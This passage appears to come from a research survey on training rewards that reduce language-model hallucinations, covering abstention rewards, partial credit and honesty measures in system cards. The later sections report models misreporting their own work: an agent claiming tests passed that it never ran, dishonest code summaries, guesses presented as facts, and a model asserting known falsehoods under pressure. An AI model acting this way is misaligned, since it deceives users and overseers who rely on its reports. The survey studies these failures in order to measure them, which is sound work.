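| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of wrong answers by about 29 percentage points and the share of correct answers by about 8 points. The pattern was similar without retrieved documents and with a second model.

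The value of an abstention sets how sure a model should be before it answers. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If abstaining earns a, the model should answer only when

p > (1 + a) / 2

Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on one of the question sets. The second column comes from the formula, on the assumption that the model can judge its own chances.

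| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance is above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of zero for abstaining because it gave the highest share of correct answers minus wrong ones. But that measure also values an abstention at zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the 0.5 reward would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. As with the editor's penalties for missed embellishments and wrongful accusations, the best choice depends on the value assigned to each outcome. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

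A further distinction, between questions within and beyond the model's knowledge, didn't help. Wei and colleagues labeled a question as beyond the model's knowledge if the model got it wrong in all 256 attempts before training, and then gave +1 for abstaining on it. Adding this rule to the three-way reward lowered the average score (correct minus wrong) from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model changed during training.

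Two labels can also be enough, if abstentions get the same label as correct answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a reward of 1 to any answer that did not contradict retrieved web pages and 0 to any that did. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned 1. To stop the model from always abstaining, they penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Wrong answers fell by 44.4% on one set of factual questions and 21.7% on another.

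None of these rewards distinguishes an inference from an embellishment. Under Wei and colleagues' scheme, an invented detail in a correct answer doesn't lower the model's reward if the program that checks the answers accepts the answer.

### Training on finer distinctions

Chen and colleagues also tested whether partial credit works better than an all-or-nothing reward. The partial-credit reward scored each answer by the share of its claims that the evidence supported. For the smaller of their two models, the all-or-nothing reward reduced hallucinations in long answers by 43.0%, and partial credit reduced them by 29.1%. With the larger model, partial credit also lowered scores on a test of general helpfulness by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. Chen and colleagues think models can earn partial credit by changing their style.

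However, the two rewards also treated unverifiable claims differently. The all-or-nothing reward penalised only contradictions, so embellishments that no web page mentioned went unpenalised. This difference resembles the one between the factual and faithfulness rules that Valjakka and colleagues compared, and it makes it hard to attribute the result to partial credit alone.

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, found the opposite. Their reward for an answer with n wrong facts was

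r = e^(−η × min(n, γ))

where η sets how quickly the reward falls and γ caps the number of errors that count. This reward produced more faithful answers than one that gave credit only to perfect answers. The difference from Chen and colleagues' result may be due to the task. These financial answers contained about 11 to 13 separate facts on average, so an all-or-nothing reward treats an answer with one wrong date like an answer with ten errors. But Yin and colleagues labelled each fact only as consistent or inconsistent with the source. Their reward counts errors more finely and does not distinguish kinds of error.

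Telling a model where the errors are may help a little. In *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained one hallucination detector on RAGTruth with yes/no labels for whole answers, and another that also had to mark the hallucinated passages. The second was better at finding the passages, with an F1 score of 50.4 instead of 44.4. On the yes/no task, it scored only 0.7 points higher (78.1 instead of 77.4), which could be chance variation between training runs.

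Other researchers reward support and correctness separately. In *EvidenceRL* (2026), a small medical model trained only for correct diagnoses scored 0.564 for how well the evidence supported them. Adding a separate reward for support raised that score to 0.770, while accuracy fell from 0.575 to 0.545. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer made small models' reasoning less faithful, even when the answer was correct. These results favour keeping faithfulness and factuality separate, which is different from grading the unsupported claims.

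*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which concerns questions about satellite and aerial images, comes closest to training on grades. A detector classifies each error in a model's reasoning, and the reward depends on the error's severity. Reasoning with no detected hallucination scores 1, the most serious factual errors score 0, and the mildest logical errors score up to 0.475. A model that identifies the image's contents correctly but draws a bad conclusion is therefore penalized less than one that describes an object that isn't there.

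The trained models' accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 to 11.6 points across four benchmarks. The main tests removed whole parts of the method, such as the step in which a model revises its reasoning, but did not replace the severity scores with a yes/no label. They therefore don't show whether the types contributed to the gains.

The error types may also be less reliable than the yes/no labels. Three AI judges labelled the detector's training data. The researchers counted a hallucination only if at least two judges found one, but they kept an error type if even one of those judges named it.

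Published gains from this kind of training can be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated one method that rewards factual answers and got about a tenth of the original improvement, though with only 11% of the training steps.

### Honesty measures in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and outside evaluators publish their own results. Some of these reports now list wrong answers separately from abstentions. According to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which balances factual recall against invented facts, but 15th on how often a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer.

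An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 questions, model A gets 65 right and 30 wrong and abstains on five. Model B gets 45 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 43. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, A scores 35 and B scores 33. But A gives a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 22% for B.

Anthropic also divides honesty by what a model makes up or hides. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for invented facts and invented inputs, such as a file the user never attached. *Section 4a*, another part of that summary, lists important omissions and misleading claims about the model's own actions. These categories don't grade how far a claim goes beyond its evidence.

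A model's claims about its own work are easier to check than most claims, because a log usually records what the model did. If a coding agent reports that all the tests passed but the log shows it never ran them, the report is unsupported even if the tests would have passed. The log is also evidence about honesty. The agent took the actions itself, so an innocent mistake is less likely, although a model can lose track of a long session. The MASK benchmark, by contrast, needed separate questions to find out what models believed.

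*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of failures in 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. The six recurring patterns included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A rater who looked only for false claims would miss any guesses that turned out to be right.

Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed the same system card, reports a "dishonest-summary rate" of 4.6% for code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gives no figure for agreement between raters. Moderate grading errors couldn't explain such a large gap, but they could greatly affect the lower rate. If a grader wrongly flagged three in every 100 honest summaries, more than half of the 4.6% would be false alarms.

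A model can also be honest about its own work but say false things when asked to. In a system card covering the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. A single honesty score could hide this weakness if the model did well on other tests.

According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI measured hallucinations in GPT-5.5 on real conversations that users had flagged. This avoids the artificiality of planted errors, but users can flag only what they notice. They are less likely to flag a plausible embellishment than an obvious mistake, so a model could improve on this test and still invent as many details as before.
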